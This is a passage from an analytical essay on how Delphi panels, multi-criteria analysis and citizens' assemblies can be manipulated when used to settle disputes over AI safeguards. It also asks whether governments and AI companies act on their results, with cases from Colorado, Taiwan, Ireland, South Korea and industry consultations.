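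The same applies to the approval rule that made people more open to AI agents in 2025. An agent that asks before every payment is safer, but a user who has to approve 50 steps might as well do the task without it. Organisers could ask how many interruptions people would accept. They could also ask whether people would still support outside testing if it delayed a useful medical model by two weeks, ten weeks or six months, and report the share who said yes to each.

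## Can an interested party steer the result?

Each party to the safeguard dispute has a preferred outcome, and whoever pays for the process may have one too. They could try to influence the list of options, the choice of participants, the information participants receive, their answers or the final summary. How much they gain depends on the method. The organiser of a Delphi panel can mislead all its members at once, and a developer that holds a third of the weight in an MCDA workshop can change the outcome by lying, but planting one friendly person in a deliberative poll of 200 would achieve almost nothing.

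### The question and the options

Whoever draws up the list of options can sometimes choose the winner without anybody lying. Suppose an official leaves staged release out of the regulator's analysis because it seems complicated. Outside testing and incident reporting keep the same scores, since each is the best or worst option on every criterion. With the average of the parties' honest weights, incident reporting, the developer's favourite, beats outside testing by 57 to 43. Staged release would have won with 67.

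Multi-criteria analysis is especially easy to steer through the choice of options, because it can only rank the options on its list. Delphi panellists, by contrast, can often add their own questions, and members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals. The obvious defence is to let every party add options before scoring starts.

Deliberative polls share the weakness, because participants rate the proposals they receive. Company-funded forums on AI are a good test case. *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the announcement by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab of a 2025 forum on AI agents, names Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as members of the group behind it. The lab expected the forum to improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want, build trust with users, and help the industry develop common standards. The forum could meet all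 these goals without asking whether companies should release agents at all, or who should test them first. An earlier Meta forum had asked how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which assumes that they should.

There is no sign that the sponsors altered the results. Outsiders checked the briefing material, the lab promised in advance to publish the findings, and participants ended up wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks. A company also has a legitimate reason to ask about features it can change. The sponsors' influence lies in which questions were left out, and readers can see these gaps in the list of proposals. Because of these gaps, it would be misleading for a company to later cite such a forum as evidence that the public accepts its agents in general. Organisers could reduce the risk by inviting the sponsor's critics to write some of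 the proposals, or by reserving a session for topics that participants choose, as the Belgian organisers did.

### The choice of participants

Inviting sympathetic people is probably the easiest way to steer a Delphi panel or an MCDA workshop, and it is hard to prove. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts to compare a panel against, and an organiser who invites mostly independent evaluators can say that evaluators know most about evaluation. In MCDA, the parties can protect themselves by fixing each side's total weight before anyone joins. In the earlier example, adding three developers put incident reporting first, but it would have changed nothing if all four developers had shared a fixed third of the weight. In a Delphi, the organisers can give each side the same number of nominations and publish the names of everyone they invited, including those who refused.

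A mini-public's lottery takes most of this choice away from the organisers, but it gives volunteers a way to manipulate the selection. Organisers usually have to trust what volunteers say about themselves, and quotas give some volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. A fifth of the population is less concerned about climate change, so that group gets two of the ten seats. Of the 100 people who volunteer, only four belong to it. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth is one of 96 people competing for eight seats and has a chance of about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40%. Nobody can check her opinion, and she could easily guess that people who care little about the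 climate seldom volunteer.

If ten concerned volunteers told the same lie, 14 people would compete for the two seats meant for less concerned people. Each liar would have only a 14% chance of a seat, but together they would win an average of 1.4 of the two. A campaign group could therefore gain from a coordinated lie, and the panel would still look balanced on paper.

LEXIMIN, the selection algorithm that raises the lowest chances as far as possible, makes lying more rewarding because it doesn't limit the highest chances. The earlier panel of five needed exactly three people under 40 and exactly three women. The only young woman among the volunteers was certain of a seat, while each of the nine older women had a 22% chance. If a 42-year-old among them says she is 39, her chance rises to 60% and the real young woman's falls from 100% to 60%.

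Flanigan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one liar can go from no chance of selection to a certain seat, however many people volunteer. They also tested simple strategies on data from eight real selections. Claiming the least represented answer on every trait still worked well against the LEXIMIN selection algorithm when they enlarged the pool of volunteers many times over. A liar using this strategy needs to know only which kinds of people tend not to volunteer.

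An algorithm that keeps the highest chance as low as possible removes much of the incentive, but it left at least one volunteer with no chance in all eight cases. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which looks for the lottery with the smallest value of

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

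Suppose the average chance is 10%. A lottery with chances from 5% to 40% scores 4 + 2 = 6, while one with chances from 4% to 20% scores 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. Goldilocks selects the second because its score is lower. In most of the real cases that Baharav and Flanigan examined, Goldilocks brought both the highest and lowest chances close to the best possible values. Another option is to make every valid panel equally likely. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions about the volunteers, this method resists this kind of lying as well as any method can.

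No algorithm can completely remove the incentive to misreport traits, since a quota for a group that seldom volunteers has to give its members better odds of selection. Organisers can also reduce the incentive by recruiting more volunteers, checking ages and addresses against documents, and dropping quotas on traits that nobody can verify. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that, with a well-chosen algorithm, just doubling the usual number of volunteers would help substantially. Dropping the unverifiable traits would harm an assembly on AI, because they include people's attitudes to the technology, which are among the things organisers most need to balance. It would be better to ask about those attitudes in a first questionnaire, before people know which answers are scarce.

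Organisers could cheat too, by repeating the draw until they like the result. Publishing a numbered list of panels and then drawing the number live, as in Michigan, prevents this. Baharav and Flanigan found that turning a Goldilocks lottery into such a list reduced its fairness and resistance to lying little or not at all.

### Participants who do not exist

A more basic problem with online consultations is that the participants may be invented. In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution authority considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts press reports that the authority received more than 20,000 apparently AI-generated comments against the plan. Its board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed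 authors, and at least three said they had not written anything. The board rejected the plan, and insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision.

A consultant had sent the messages through a company that sells AI-powered "grassroots advocacy". The staff's sample was too small to show how many of the 20,000 were forged, and some people may have agreed to lend their names. But the board voted without a quick way to check.

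Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill in response, SB 1159. Both houses passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the first of its two main provisions, AI systems do not count as "persons" or members of the public in seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and rule-making. The second bans knowingly using AI to make it look as though a real person has dealt with a government agency. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text.

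People may still use AI to write their own comments, provided they don't send more than an ordinary person would. That seems right, because a disabled resident who dictates a comment to a chatbot is still expressing their own opinion. But the law therefore also allows services like Objector, a British website that scans planning applications and drafts objections for neighbours within minutes. An agency could still receive thousands of polished letters from real people who had each spent very little time thinking about the subject.

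The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the definition of a person would have much effect, since no agency treated AI systems as people. The ban on impersonation targets the real abuse, but that section sets no penalty of its own, and an agency has to spot a fake before it can act. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI providers to offer, but the 2024 act that established that requirement covered images, audio and video, not emails like those the air authority received.

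Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials would have to question people to find out whether they were human, although California allows people to comment at local meetings under an alias. An official could also dismiss a real critic as a bot. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, accepts that verification is a problem but thinks the principle matters however well the state can enforce it. He argues that if a rich interest group can automate participation at no extra cost per comment, participation has in effect been abolished.

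Mini-publics avoid most of this problem because the organisers send invitations to a random sample of real addresses. Someone with 20,000 false identities gains nothing unless an invitation happens to reach one of them. Members of an assembly then spend days in the same room, whereas an online deliberative poll needs a separate identity check, and even then a participant could read out a chatbot's arguments.

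A Delphi panel that recruits through a public form, as Saeri and colleagues partly did, is easier to infiltrate. If the earlier panel on outside testing had 20 members, 11 fake experts who all answered 60% would push its median from 20% to at least 40%. A short video call with each applicant would stop most impostors without compromising the method, because panellists need to be anonymous to one another, not to the organisers. Real experts who let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire are harder to catch. If ten of them use the same model, the organisers may get ten copies of one answer and mistake them for agreement.

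### False feedback and slanted briefings

Delphi panellists learn what the rest of the group thinks only from the organisers. An experiment at Portland State University in the 1970s tested what happens when the organisers lie. Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, who were studying for a business degree, took part in a Delphi on thirty factual statements. Each group received falsified statistics about its own answers to a different half of the statements, so each served as a comparison for the other.

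The false statistics moved the officers' answers strongly towards the one the experimenter wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. A second experiment, on questions of value, had a similar result.

Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, tested the same idea at Iowa State University with a task on which judgments should have been harder to distort. Panellists with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes. Although they could see the shapes, most of them moved towards the false group answer, and the effect again grew with each round.

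The panellists' own confidence would not have exposed the deception. The misled officers became less confident overall, while Tolon's panellists mostly became more confident.

An organiser can shift the result a long way with a modest pull, because the effect builds up over the rounds. Suppose the panel's real median is 20%, the organiser reports 40% after every round, and each time the panellists move a quarter of the way towards the reported figure. The median rises to 25%, then to about 29%, then to about 32%, so three rounds of false feedback move it more than half the way to 40%. The organiser can then publish every answer from the final round, and an auditor who checks them will find that the panellists did give those answers.

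A panel on AI safeguards might be harder to fool than the officers and mathematicians, who had little at stake. Someone who has tested powerful models for years may trust that experience over the median the organiser reports. An organiser who passes on reasons would have to invent some to support the false figure. But suspicious convergence would not prove fraud. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* notes that people who see one another's estimates can herd towards a wrong answer even when nobody deceives them.

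An easy defence is to let the panellists check the arithmetic. After each round, the organisers would send everyone the complete list of answers, each with a code that only its author recognised. Panellists could find their own answers and calculate the median themselves. The organisers could no longer change a real answer without its author noticing. They could still add invented answers, so an outsider would have to confirm how many people were on the panel.

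Selective facts are harder to guard against than false numbers. In the experiment by Dalkey and colleagues, more people revised their answers when given a relevant fact. A dishonest organiser could exploit this without stating anything false, by circulating the cases in which outside evaluators found a flaw that the developer had missed and leaving out those in which they found nothing. The safety group and the developer should therefore both be able to contribute facts and see what the other has contributed.

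Members of a mini-public rely even more on the information they are given, because most of them know little about the subject beforehand. Whether discussion can undo a slanted presentation seems to depend on who takes part. In an experiment published in 2003, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The slant lost its effect on people who then talked with readers of the other article, but not on those who talked only with readers of the same one.

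The Australian deliberative poll on becoming a republic also gives some grounds for optimism, because participants mostly abandoned the campaigners' apparent framing of the issue. But they had heard the campaign before they arrived, and the organisers then gave them other ways to see the question.

A slanted briefing booklet is more dangerous than a slanted campaign because every member reads the same booklet. Their discussions will then resemble those of the groups in which everyone had read the same article, even if the members differ in age, education and politics. A good facilitator can make sure that everyone speaks, but can't supply an argument that nobody in the room has heard, so it is important for people with opposing views to approve the booklet and choose the speakers. An organiser could measure the effect of a slanted briefing by giving a slightly one-sided one to half the rooms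 in a deliberative poll and comparing the results, then telling everyone afterwards.

### Lying about priorities

In MCDA, the parties supply the weights themselves, and nobody can observe whether they are honest. The developer really gives low cost a weight of 0.6 and so prefers incident reporting, but staged release wins when all three parties are honest. The developer might try exaggerating what it cares about most, or it might pretend to care about something else:

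| What the developer claims to care about | Outside testing | Staged release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true priorities | 43 | **67** | 57 |
| Only cost | 37 | **68** | 63 |
| Only enforceability | 37 | 61 | **63** |

Exaggerating its concern about cost doesn't work for the developer, because this raises the score of incident reporting but also helps staged release, which scores 70 on low cost. Pretending to care only about enforceability works because staged release scores just 50 on that criterion. Incident reporting scores 100 on both criteria, so its total is the same under either lie, and only the effect on staged release matters. The developer could also split the weight between enforceability and cost, as long as enforceability got more than about two-thirds.

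If the safety group expects the trick and retaliates by claiming to care only about harm reduction, the totals become 47 for testing, 63 for staged release and 53 for reporting. Staged release wins again, but two of the three sets of weights are now false and would badly mislead anyone who later used them to learn how the parties value safety and speed.

This is an example of a general problem. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings. If the rule doesn't use chance, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order, then either one person always gets their favourite or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard also proved a version for procedures in which people submit something other than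 a ranking, such as weights.

The theorem proves only that such a situation exists, not how often one arises or whether a would-be liar would recognise it. The developer has to know roughly what weights the others will give, because the same lie would fail if they cared a little more about harm reduction. Flanigan and Volić report that in about 3,000 real elections with ranked ballots, ranking a strong rival low, which resembles the developer's trick, was not a problem under instant-runoff voting, where the candidate with the fewest first places drops out and the count is repeated. It was a slight weakness of methods that compare candidates in pairs. This is only modest reassurance for an MCDA workshop, because three parties who have argued for months know one another's positions well, while few voters in a large election can predict the count.

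The theorem also doesn't apply when people's possible rankings are limited in certain ways. They are here if the three parties accept the same scores, because their preferences then fit the line from light to strict. The regulator could ask each party for its favourite and choose the middle one, which is staged release. The developer can't improve on this by lying. If it named staged release, nothing would change, and if it named outside testing, it would get outside testing, which it likes less. So averaging the weights lets the developer steer the result, and the regulator can prevent this by using another rule.

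The regulator could also keep the weights but give each safeguard the median of the three parties' totals instead of the mean. With honest answers, the medians are 40 for testing, 67 for staged release and 60 for reporting. If the developer claims to care only about enforceability, staged release falls to 64 but still wins. No lie by the developer can put reporting first, because the other two parties' totals keep the median for staged release at 64 or above and the median for reporting at 60 or below.

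Medians protect Delphi panels in the same way. Suppose a developer's employee on a panel of 20 believes that testing would remove 10% of the risk but answers 0%. The mean falls by half a percentage point, while a median of 20% doesn't change. But a median also doesn't reflect how strongly an outlier feels, so a developer that really would go bankrupt gets no more weight than one that is bluffing.

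Publishing the reasons for each party's weights makes some lies embarrassing. To carry out its plan, the developer would have to state publicly that it doesn't mind a ten-week delay and places no value on reducing harm. Journalists could compare this with its lobbying. The analyst could also ask whether it would accept seven more weeks of delay for a tiny improvement in enforceability, as its weights imply. Better still, the regulator could announce that it will use the same weights for later decisions, such as how long each stage of a release should last. A developer that had said it didn't mind delay would then struggle to object to long stages.

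Sensitivity analysis can show how much the result depends on one party, but not whether that party is lying. Without the dishonest developer, staged release leads reporting by 67 to 45 instead of trailing it, which is a reason to check the developer's answers. But the result also depends on one party when everyone answers honestly, since reporting would then win by 70 to 65.5 without the safety group.

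Members of a mini-public have much less reason to misstate their priorities. They seldom have money at stake, and one private vote among 40 or 200 rarely changes the result. Lobbyists might try to persuade them between meetings, particularly in an assembly that lasts for months. Organisers can make this harder by keeping members' names confidential until the final vote.

### The summary

Whoever reports the result can steer it even when everyone has answered honestly. A Delphi organiser edits the panellists' reasons and may be able to choose a consensus rule that produces the finding they want. An MCDA analyst can try several methods, such as the weighted sum and PROMETHEE, and report the most convenient result. Announcing the rule and the method before collecting any answers would prevent both kinds of selection.

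An assembly is better protected than a deliberative poll because its members can approve the text, as the Swiss members did. Participants in a deliberative poll usually go home after the second survey, and the sponsor or the university writes the press release. Outsiders can check the release only if the organisers publish every question with the results for participants and controls. The lab did this for Meta's 2023 forum.

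Organisers increasingly use AI to write summaries, which gives whoever sets up the model a new way to influence the result. Weinberg describes how California's online programme, Engaged California, used AI to analyse more than a thousand detailed responses from residents after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. In a later exercise on making government more efficient, officials could trace each recommendation back to comments by particular state employees. These links let a reader check whether a summary has invented an opinion, but not whether it has left one out. To find omissions, an independent reviewer could draw 50 comments at random and count how many the summary reflects.

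### Who could get away with it

People who manipulate a process successfully don't usually report it, so the last column of this table is a judgement, not a measurement:

| Process | Who is best placed to manipulate it | Likely method | Cost | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | The organiser | False feedback or a friendly panel | Almost nothing | Low, unless panellists can check the figures |
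| MCDA | A party to the dispute, or whoever lists the options | False weights or a missing option | Almost nothing | Moderate if weights and reasons are public |
| Mini-public | The sponsor | A narrow question or a slanted briefing | The price of the event, up to about £200,000 for a deliberative poll | High for the question, lower for the briefing |
| Open online consultation | Anyone with suitable software | Invented participants | Very little per comment | Low for each comment, higher for a sudden flood |

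A dishonest sponsor of a citizens' assembly has to spend the most and needs the cooperation of organisers, speakers and facilitators, any of whom might reveal the manipulation, whereas a dishonest Delphi organiser can act alone. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore watch the Delphi organiser most closely, even though a panel of experts answering questionnaires may look like the least political of the three methods.

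The regulator can rely on the parties for much of this scrutiny, because each has a strong reason to catch the others cheating. The developer will notice if a briefing exaggerates what outside evaluators can find, and the safety group will notice if the list of options leaves out staged release. For this to work, both have to see the material before the participants do, with enough time to object.

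## Do governments and companies act on the results?

Even a process that nobody has manipulated may change nothing. A regulator that commissions a Delphi panel, a multi-criteria ranking or a citizens' jury can adopt the result, reject it and explain why, or ignore it. Suppose a jury recommends outside testing with a delay of at most three weeks. The regulator could write this into its rules, refuse and explain publicly that evaluators need at least six weeks to find serious flaws, or post the jury's report on its website and do nothing more.

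A refusal with reasons is not necessarily a failure, because critics can check the reasons, for example by asking evaluators whether six weeks is really the minimum. Adopting the jury's recommendation doesn't prove that the jury had influence, since the regulator may have planned to require testing anyway. The most convincing evidence of influence comes from governments that did something they had previously opposed.

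### Why counting adopted recommendations misleads

For *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, the OECD could find out what had happened to the recommendations from only 55 of the nearly 300 processes in its database. In 76% of those 55, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they had carried out none. The overall implementation rate is probably lower, because officials have more reason to publicise recommendations they acted on.

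Counting adopted recommendations also gives each one equal weight. Suppose a jury makes ten recommendations. Nine are for the regulator to publish guidance or run training courses, and the tenth is for it to require outside testing. If the regulator adopts only the first nine, it can report an adoption rate of 90%, even though it rejected the only recommendation that would have placed any burden on the developer.

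Governments do seem to act selectively on proposals. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Proposals were less likely to be adopted if they cost a lot, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the municipality. Many of these processes were open to anyone, unlike a panel chosen by lot, but officials have the same reasons to prefer cheap proposals from either.

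Counting is even harder when governments adopt proposals only in part. In 2019 and 2020, a French climate convention of 150 people chosen by lot wrote 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that they would go "without filter" to parliament, to voters or into regulations, but he later rejected three. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for citizens' assemblies, puts the share implemented at more than 60%. The environmental news site Reporterre reported that the government had taken up 10%.

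Timing explains some of this gap, because Reporterre published its count in March 2021, months before parliament passed the main climate law. Much of the rest probably comes from proposals that the government weakened. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, but the law ended them only where a train took less than two and a half hours. A reviewer could reasonably count that proposal as either adopted or rejected. The convention's members were closer to Reporterre's view, and in early 2021 they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

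An estimate of how much of the intended effect survived would tell readers more than any label. If a jury asked for outside testing of every powerful model and the regulator exempted half of them, the rule might remove 10% of the risk instead of 20%, and a report could give both figures.

### Governments that followed the result

Supporters of assemblies often point to Ireland, as Landemore, Sorota and Tang did in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In 2017, 64% of voting members of the Irish assembly wanted abortion to be legal for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, the government drafted a law, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66.4% to 33.6%.

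The two percentages are close, but they measure support for different things, since the referendum only gave parliament the power to legislate. The committee had also rejected some of the assembly's recommendations, including allowing abortion for serious but non-fatal abnormalities of the foetus, which 80% of the assembly had supported. The government did very little about the same assembly's reports on fixed-term parliaments and on how Ireland runs its referendums. The assembly succeeded on abortion partly because opinion was already moving and party leaders had good reason to want someone else to go first on a subject that split their own members. An Irish parliamentary committee has since called for an assembly on AI, an issue the parties are under less pressure to settle.

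A South Korean poll is better evidence of influence, because its result went against the president's position. Moon Jae-in had campaigned on cancelling two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In 2017, when they were more than a quarter built, his government stopped construction, organised a deliberative poll and promised to follow the result. At the start, about 37% of people wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them, and the rest were undecided. By the end, the 471 participants favoured finishing them by 59.5% to 40.5%, and within days the government announced that construction would resume.

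The undecided split in much the same proportions as everyone else, so the poll helped undecided people choose a side more than it converted opponents. Moon may also have welcomed a way out of a promise that had become expensive. Even so, he had committed himself to a yes-or-no question with a deadline, and anyone could see whether construction resumed. The other main finding was that a small majority of participants wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power. Moon's government kept that policy, but his successor reversed it.

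Taiwan has acted on the results of a mini-public about AI. Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, describes the case on the website *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*. Fraudsters were using AI to make advertisements in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared to recommend investments. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, asking what the government should do, and drew 447 people by lot from the thousands who volunteered. They met in 44 online rooms, and 85% backed measures that included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes. A law followed with support from several parties.

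This is Tang's own account, and the ministry presumably already wanted to act on the scams. The participants may have contributed by showing legislators that making platforms pay would be popular. The case was also politically easy, because almost nobody in Taiwan defends fraudsters and the main companies that stood to lose were foreign. A rule that delayed a useful medical model would face more opposition.

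### Experts who write rules for themselves

Delphi panels have a simpler route to influence when participants will also use the result. Medical researchers often use these panels to write guidelines. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) used one for CONSORT-AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about clinical trials of AI systems. In two survey rounds, 103 people assessed 29 candidate items. A smaller group then met for two days to settle the list, which added 14 items to the standard checklist for trials.

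Researchers could start using the CONSORT-AI checklist without a new law. Martindale and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 trials published after it came out and found that the median trial reported 90% of its items. But only ten of the trial reports mentioned using it, and only three of the 52 journals involved endorsed or required it. Many of the researchers were probably following the older checklist for all trials, which CONSORT-AI includes, or good practice in general, so the 90% figure measures how closely the trials matched CONSORT-AI more than how much it influenced them.

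Trial reports often didn't explain how others could access the AI system or its code, which a company might prefer to keep secret. They also often omitted the version of the algorithm tested, although stating it has no downside, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. A similar panel could write a standard form for AI incident reports, which developers might use willingly to avoid designing their own. The form would be much less likely to influence a developer that didn't want to report an incident at all.

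### Colorado's closed-door deal

Colorado tried to settle its dispute over AI through bargaining among interest groups. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, and technology companies said it would drive developers out of the state.

Two attempts to amend Colorado's AI law failed in 2025, according to *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), an article in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, led a task force to fix it but dropped his bill when few participants supported it. In a special session that August, two rival bills failed because of disputes over liability, and legislators instead postponed the law until the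 end of June 2026.

Polis then chose a working group himself. It began meeting in private in October 2025. Business and technology groups were often on one side, with civil rights and labour groups on the other. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of the state's AI legislation, lists consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists among those represented. On 17 March 2026, the group announced unanimous support for a replacement.

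The bills in the special session had failed over liability, so the group's agreement on it was probably its most important achievement. One of the failed bills would have made developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim could recover all the damages from either. If an employer misused a hiring tool and a court awarded $100,000, the developer might have had to pay all of it. Under the deal, each pays according to its share of the fault, and a developer pays nothing if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or marketed.

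The vote was unanimous, but Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 law, told KUNC that the "yes" votes had come with many caveats (*AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026). The Colorado Technology Association said it had voted to move the framework forward on the basis of "targeted revisions".

The legislature passed a replacement law in May, and Polis signed it on the 14th. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports broad support from both parties. Rodriguez sponsored this law too, and said of the earlier one that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), traces the changes to the group's report, although it calls the group a legislative committee. The legislature kept the structure of the deal but changed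 some of its terms:

| | March deal | Law signed in May |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after a decision goes against someone | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Time to correct a violation before penalties | 90 days | 60 days, until 2030, and not for deliberate or repeated violations |
| Contracts between developers and deployers | Remain enforceable | Void where a company shifts liability for its own discrimination |

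The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) gives the 60-day period, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the rule on contracts. Both changes favour consumers, but Holland & Knight also notes special accommodations for insurers, lenders and healthcare organisations.

This was a success by the usual measure, because the parties agreed and the legislature enacted most of what they had agreed on. Whether the result was good depends on what the parties gave up. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, lists the protections removed. Companies no longer have a specific duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, nor do they have to report to the attorney general. Deployers no longer have to run risk-management programmes or assess a system's impact. People still receive notice and an explanation, can correct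 wrong data, and can sometimes have a human review the decision. The new law therefore mostly helps people after an AI system has contributed to a decision against them, whereas the old one also tried to stop a discriminatory system from reaching them.

The working group was only partly responsible for the replacement law. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Voting against the replacement would have meant keeping a law that the state could not then enforce. But the group had reached its deal more than a month before the court's order, when the 2024 law was still due to take effect in June. That deadline gave the companies a reason to bargain. The consumer groups may have accepted so little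 because the legislature had already postponed the law and might do so again.

The group's bargaining produced wording that legislators could turn into a bill and secured the support of organisations that had blocked earlier bills. Stanford's deliberative poll on the same law, held the month the group first met, was unlikely to achieve either. Its participants could say what they thought of impact assessments, but they couldn't offer anything in exchange for keeping them, and no official had promised to respond.

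On the other hand, nobody in the working group was there simply as a member of the public. An applicant whom an algorithm had turned down for a flat couldn't attend the meetings and had to hope that a consumer group would speak for her. The group gave up impact assessments in exchange for notices and explanations without asking a cross-section of Coloradans whether that was fair. The public might have said yes, since many people would find an explanation more useful than an assessment in a company's files. A citizens' jury could have considered the trade in a weekend or two before the parties signed.

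The deal also left some of the dispute unresolved. The law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general has to write rules on what that means. This is agreement on an abstract standard, as in Sunstein's example of "reasonable" regulation. Both sides argued their positions again at the hearing on the draft rules in October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a narrower test and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw acknowledges that the state had already changed its draft in response to earlier comments. This process favours organisations with lawyers who can reply to every draft, and few rejected tenants have a lawyer.

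The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Nobody can tell whether the deal protects anyone until the law takes effect.

### What the companies changed

AI companies have consulted the public several times and can act on the answers without waiting for a parliament. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) reviews what the companies did after these consultations. Landemore advised one of OpenAI's programmes, so she knows some of this first-hand, but she is also campaigning for much larger consultations.

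In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow. Anthropic trained a test model on these principles and found it less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the following year, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from this research. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written. Landemore complains that the team consulted outside experts and the model itself, but not the public.

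Also in 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore fairly criticises the programme as far smaller than the company's reach could have supported. OpenAI came closer to giving a reasoned answer in 2025, when it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants, then changed some passages where respondents disagreed with it and explained why it would not change others. However, the respondents hadn't deliberated, and OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered.

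Meta has run more deliberative forums than either company, but it is hard to tell what they changed. If a chatbot now lets people delete its record of past conversations, as participants wanted in 2023, Meta may have listened to them or may have already planned the feature. The company could show whether a forum influenced its design by publishing its plans beforehand and listing what it changed afterwards.

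Like Meta in its forums, the other companies did not ask participants whether or when to release a model. A company that followed their answer to that question could lose its lead.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. They wrote it in September, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that AI development should slow down. They argue that the companies can't simply do so, because each fears its rivals and all of them tell Washington that if they slow down, China will win.

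Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and their reasoning depends on this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each settles for a hare only if he expects the others to give up. The stag stands for AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

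Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Each figure is what one country gains:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing down is better when *q* is above two-thirds. A country that puts *q* at one-half will race, even though both countries would prefer to slow down together. Anything that raises *q* from one-half to three-quarters changes its decision, without a world government to force it.

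Landemore and Tang say this trust requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which would help with verification. But a rival government would have little reason to believe evaluators who work for the labs and judge them against limits the labs set. Ordinary people from many countries would have no stake in any lab's success.

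Now suppose that getting ahead while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so trust won't help. This is the main objection to the proposal, because a government that sees the race this way will ignore an assembly whose conclusion it dislikes. American officials often talk as if they see it this way. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He also threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). Politicians exaggerate when they bargain, so these remarks don't prove what the US government would do if it were sure China would slow down too, but they make it hard to believe that a better witness would be enough.

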